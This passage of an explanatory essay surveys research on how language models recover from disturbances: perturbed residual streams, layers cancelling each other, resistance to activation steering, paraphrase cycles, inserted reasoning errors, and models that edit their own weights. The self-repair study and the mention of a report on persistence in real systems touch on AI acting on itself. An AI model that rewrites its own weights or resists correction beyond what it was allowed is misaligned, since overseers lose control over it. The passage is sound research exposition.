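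For prompts with different meanings, the output hardly changed at first, then switched abruptly, then hardly changed again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the switch was sharper in larger models. In untrained networks, used as a control, the output changed at a nearly steady rate. Training therefore creates regions in which many different activations lead to almost the same output. Each region resembles a basin of attraction, but a network has a great many of them, with different outputs. An image classifier that still outputs "cat" when we alter a few pixels has the same kind of stability.

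*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the stream and followed the effect from layer to layer. The stream's direction gradually returned towards that of the undisturbed run, but the angle between the two can shrink even when the disturbance remains. For example, if the undisturbed stream is (10, 0) and the disturbed one is (10, 5), the angle between them is 27 degrees. When later layers add (40, 0) to both, the angle falls to 6 degrees, although the extra 5 is still there. The paper also measured how much of the disturbance still pointed along the added vector. This amount fell roughly exponentially, so the later layers seem to have removed some of the disturbance.

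In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) made larger changes to the stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They summarized the stream's 4,096 numbers by two coordinates, moved the stream to points on a grid of these coordinates at several depths, and compared its path with an undisturbed run on one sentence. The stream returned most reliably when they moved it in the middle layers. When they moved it at the start, it often ended up far from its usual path, and the results were worse still near the end. Each grid point specifies only two coordinates, so they had to fill in the rest with average values. They acknowledge that such large jumps may not be realistic.

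*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives a more precise result. About an eighth of the way through the network, the researchers turned one part of the residual stream almost completely away from its usual direction. In seven models, it had returned to within 0.19 to 1.72 degrees of its usual direction by the second-last layer. Recovery was weaker in models that use only some of their units for each token, and the largest of these was still off by 4.7 degrees. However, this part of the stream had little immediate effect on the next token. Disturbing another part, which makes up nearly all of the stream, had an effect 50 to 1,000 times larger.

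### Why some directions recover

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, describe a mechanism that may contribute to this kind of recovery. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they scaled one layer's output from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition rose almost in proportion. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction it normally opposes, replacing some of what was missing.

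Training produces this behaviour. In a model called OLMo 7B, there was no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had appeared by 21%. The researchers suggest that one layer generates several interpretations of a token and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones. For example, "202" might belong to a number in the hundreds, thousands or millions, depending on the digits before it. They didn't test this explanation directly.

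They calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions. Many of the directions that mattered most fell into two groups. In one, adding 1 to the stream produced a response of about −1, which cancelled the change. In the other, the response was about +0.5, so the change grew to about 1.5. The stream can therefore recover from a change in one direction and amplify a change of the same size in another.

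*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) reports a search for resting points in the residual streams of four small models. Of 111 candidates, only 9 were attractors, 11 pushed the stream away and 91 resembled saddles. A saddle is like a mountain pass, where a balanced ball rolls back if pushed towards either peak but keeps going if pushed towards either valley. The numbers are approximate because the researchers estimated the flow from samples in a few dimensions. Still, they make it hard to describe the whole residual stream as a ball settling into a valley, let alone as a system pursuing a goal.

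### Staying on topic against a constant push

The experiments above disturb a network once. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed the model continuously, adding a vector associated with an unrelated subject at every token as it wrote. In one trial, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100 because it still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

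The researchers adjusted each push so that first attempts scored about 30 on average, compared with around 90 without a push. Another model scored the answers and counted a new attempt only when the text explicitly marked one.

| Condition for Llama-3.3-70B | Answers with a restart | Share of restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push | 7.4% | About half |
| Constant push, with 26 internal features switched off | 5.5% | About half |
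| Constant push, with an instruction to return to the topic | 31.7% | Slightly under half |
| No push | 0 of 7,892 | None to measure |
| No push, but an off-topic opening already written | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |

The 26 features differed in activity between relevant and irrelevant answers. Switching off random features instead didn't reduce the rate of recovery. But the last row suggests that the model doesn't need to detect the push, since reading off-topic text is enough to make it start again.

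It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. McKenzie and colleagues kept applying the push while the model continued from different openings, and scored only the new text. It scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having relevant text to continue from therefore explains about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or the model might have some further way of resisting the push.

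Answers to the user's question are a small part of what the model could write, and the target changes with the question. This target looks more like a goal than anything in the residual-stream experiments does. The model's developers hadn't specifically trained it to correct itself, but its recovery was unreliable. Only 3.8% of all answers included a restart that improved them, and the figure was below 1% in each of the four smaller models. The measure excluded silent recoveries, which would have raised these rates.

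When a model says it has made a mistake, that alone is weak evidence that it can recover. After the researchers trained a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction, it learned to produce the words that usually accompany a recovery and restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same.

### Conversations and paraphrases that settle down

A model can also disturb itself, in a sense, when each output becomes its next input. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that paraphrases a sentence, then paraphrases each result in turn. The model settles into a short cycle of versions instead of continuing to find new wordings. The square-root program similarly alternated between two guesses when its step size was 0.1375.

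If the model always paraphrases a given sentence the same way, it must eventually return to a sentence it has already written, because there are only finitely many sentences of limited length. From then on it repeats the same cycle. With a million possible sentences and a randomly chosen rule for getting from one to the next, the cycle would contain about 630 sentences on average. A much shorter cycle is therefore probably a sign that the model strongly prefers a few common phrasings.

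Each cycle is a small target set. Paraphrases should preserve meaning, so sentences about different things should settle into different cycles. To test for a basin, we could change a word partway through and see whether the old versions return. The researchers offer a way to break the cycles by intervening between rounds, so at least some disturbances are enough to escape them. The system seems to have many small basins of attraction, and we can describe it this way without supposing that the model wants to write these particular sentences.

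Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 describes a tendency that depends less on the starting point. When two copies of a Claude model talked without a set task, they tended to move from philosophical discussion to gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the models to do this.

A slight bias could be enough to produce that result. If each reply removed a tenth of the remaining distance to some favourite subject, only about 4% of the distance would be left after 30 replies. Two copies of one model share the same bias, so neither corrects the other. The set of end states is fairly small compared with all possible conversations, although its edges are vague. To test whether the conversation resists disturbance, we would have to interrupt it with another subject and see how often it comes back. Even if it did, it might return as a ball rolls back to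 the bottom of a bowl, with no process that compares the current subject with a desired one.

### Inserting a wrong step

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have a clearer target. A mathematical problem may have only one right answer, and developers often reward models for reaching it. Researchers can therefore insert an error into the working and see whether the model still reaches the right answer.

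*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) begins a model's reasoning with an unhelpful thought and lets the model continue. It measures recovery by comparing the model's accuracy with and without that thought, so a model that always recovers loses no accuracy. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a longer disturbance, a corrupted chain of reasoning, to test whether the model can undo the mistake as it keeps writing.

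Inserted text might cause trouble just because it is unfamiliar. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes two interventions that can be compared to check this. In one, a second model writes a single plausible but wrong step in the style of the existing reasoning. In another, it rewords the reasoning while keeping all the information. If only the wrong step reduces accuracy, the drop is due to the error rather than the change of wording.

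Redundancy is a problem here too, because a model may be able to answer without using its written reasoning. Suppose it normally solves 90 of 100 problems, and still solves 72 of those 90 after we insert an error into its reasoning. Its apparent recovery rate is 80%. But suppose it also gets 50 of those 72 right when we stop it immediately after the error and ask for an answer. The error didn't affect its answers to those 50, so they don't count as recoveries. The model recovered in 22 of the remaining 40, or 55%.

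*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar early check, but on mistakes that the models made themselves. The researchers asked for an answer based only on the first step of reasoning and classed the step as wrong if that answer was wrong. When the first step was wrong, the final answer was likely to be wrong too, and recovery was harder on more complex problems. Because a bad first step might only be a sign that the problem is too difficult for the model, the researchers also compared problems of similar difficulty. Inserting an error into a problem that the model normally solves is a cleaner way to tell whether the bad step or the problem's difficulty caused the failure.

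A model that recovers is close to what Flint meant by an optimizing system. It reaches one small target by a new route, and a different question would have given it a different target. But the early mistakes show that a system can aim at a goal and still have a basin of attraction too narrow for it to recover from an ordinary error.

### Repairing something outside the network

An agent that acts on its surroundings can have much longer to recover. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes one of the closest tests to Flint's builders, who repair the walls that someone knocks down at night. Researchers had a model repair a damaged copy of itself. Before the repair, the copy either stopped without answering or kept writing until it reached the 16,384-token limit. Afterwards, it again correctly answered some of 200 problems held back for testing. The researchers used the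 same random seeds before and after, so a luckier draw doesn't explain the difference.

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, compared its activations when it finished an answer with those when it ran out of tokens, then made edits along the direction between them. If a test showed that an edit had made things worse, it reconsidered the direction and where to apply it. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the results were much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4- and 9-billion ones damaged themselves, and the largest tested its edit and undid it.

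This is a feedback loop that runs through the model, its tests and the weights it edits. Only a small fraction of possible weight settings produce a working copy, and the model can adjust its method when an attempt fails. That resembles the builders much more than a ball in a valley. A program that keeps trying random edits and discards the bad ones might also succeed eventually, so we could compare its results with the model's repairs, using the same tests, to find out how much the model's reasoning contributed.

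The kind of obstacle matters too. If a programming agent fixes a bug and someone restores the bug, the agent can recover by applying the same fix again. If someone also disables the tool it used, it has to find another method, as a thermostat would have to if someone reversed its wires. We could then give the agent a different task and see whether it overcomes the same obstacle. OpenAI's August 2026 incident report documents persistence in real systems, but incidents don't include these comparisons.
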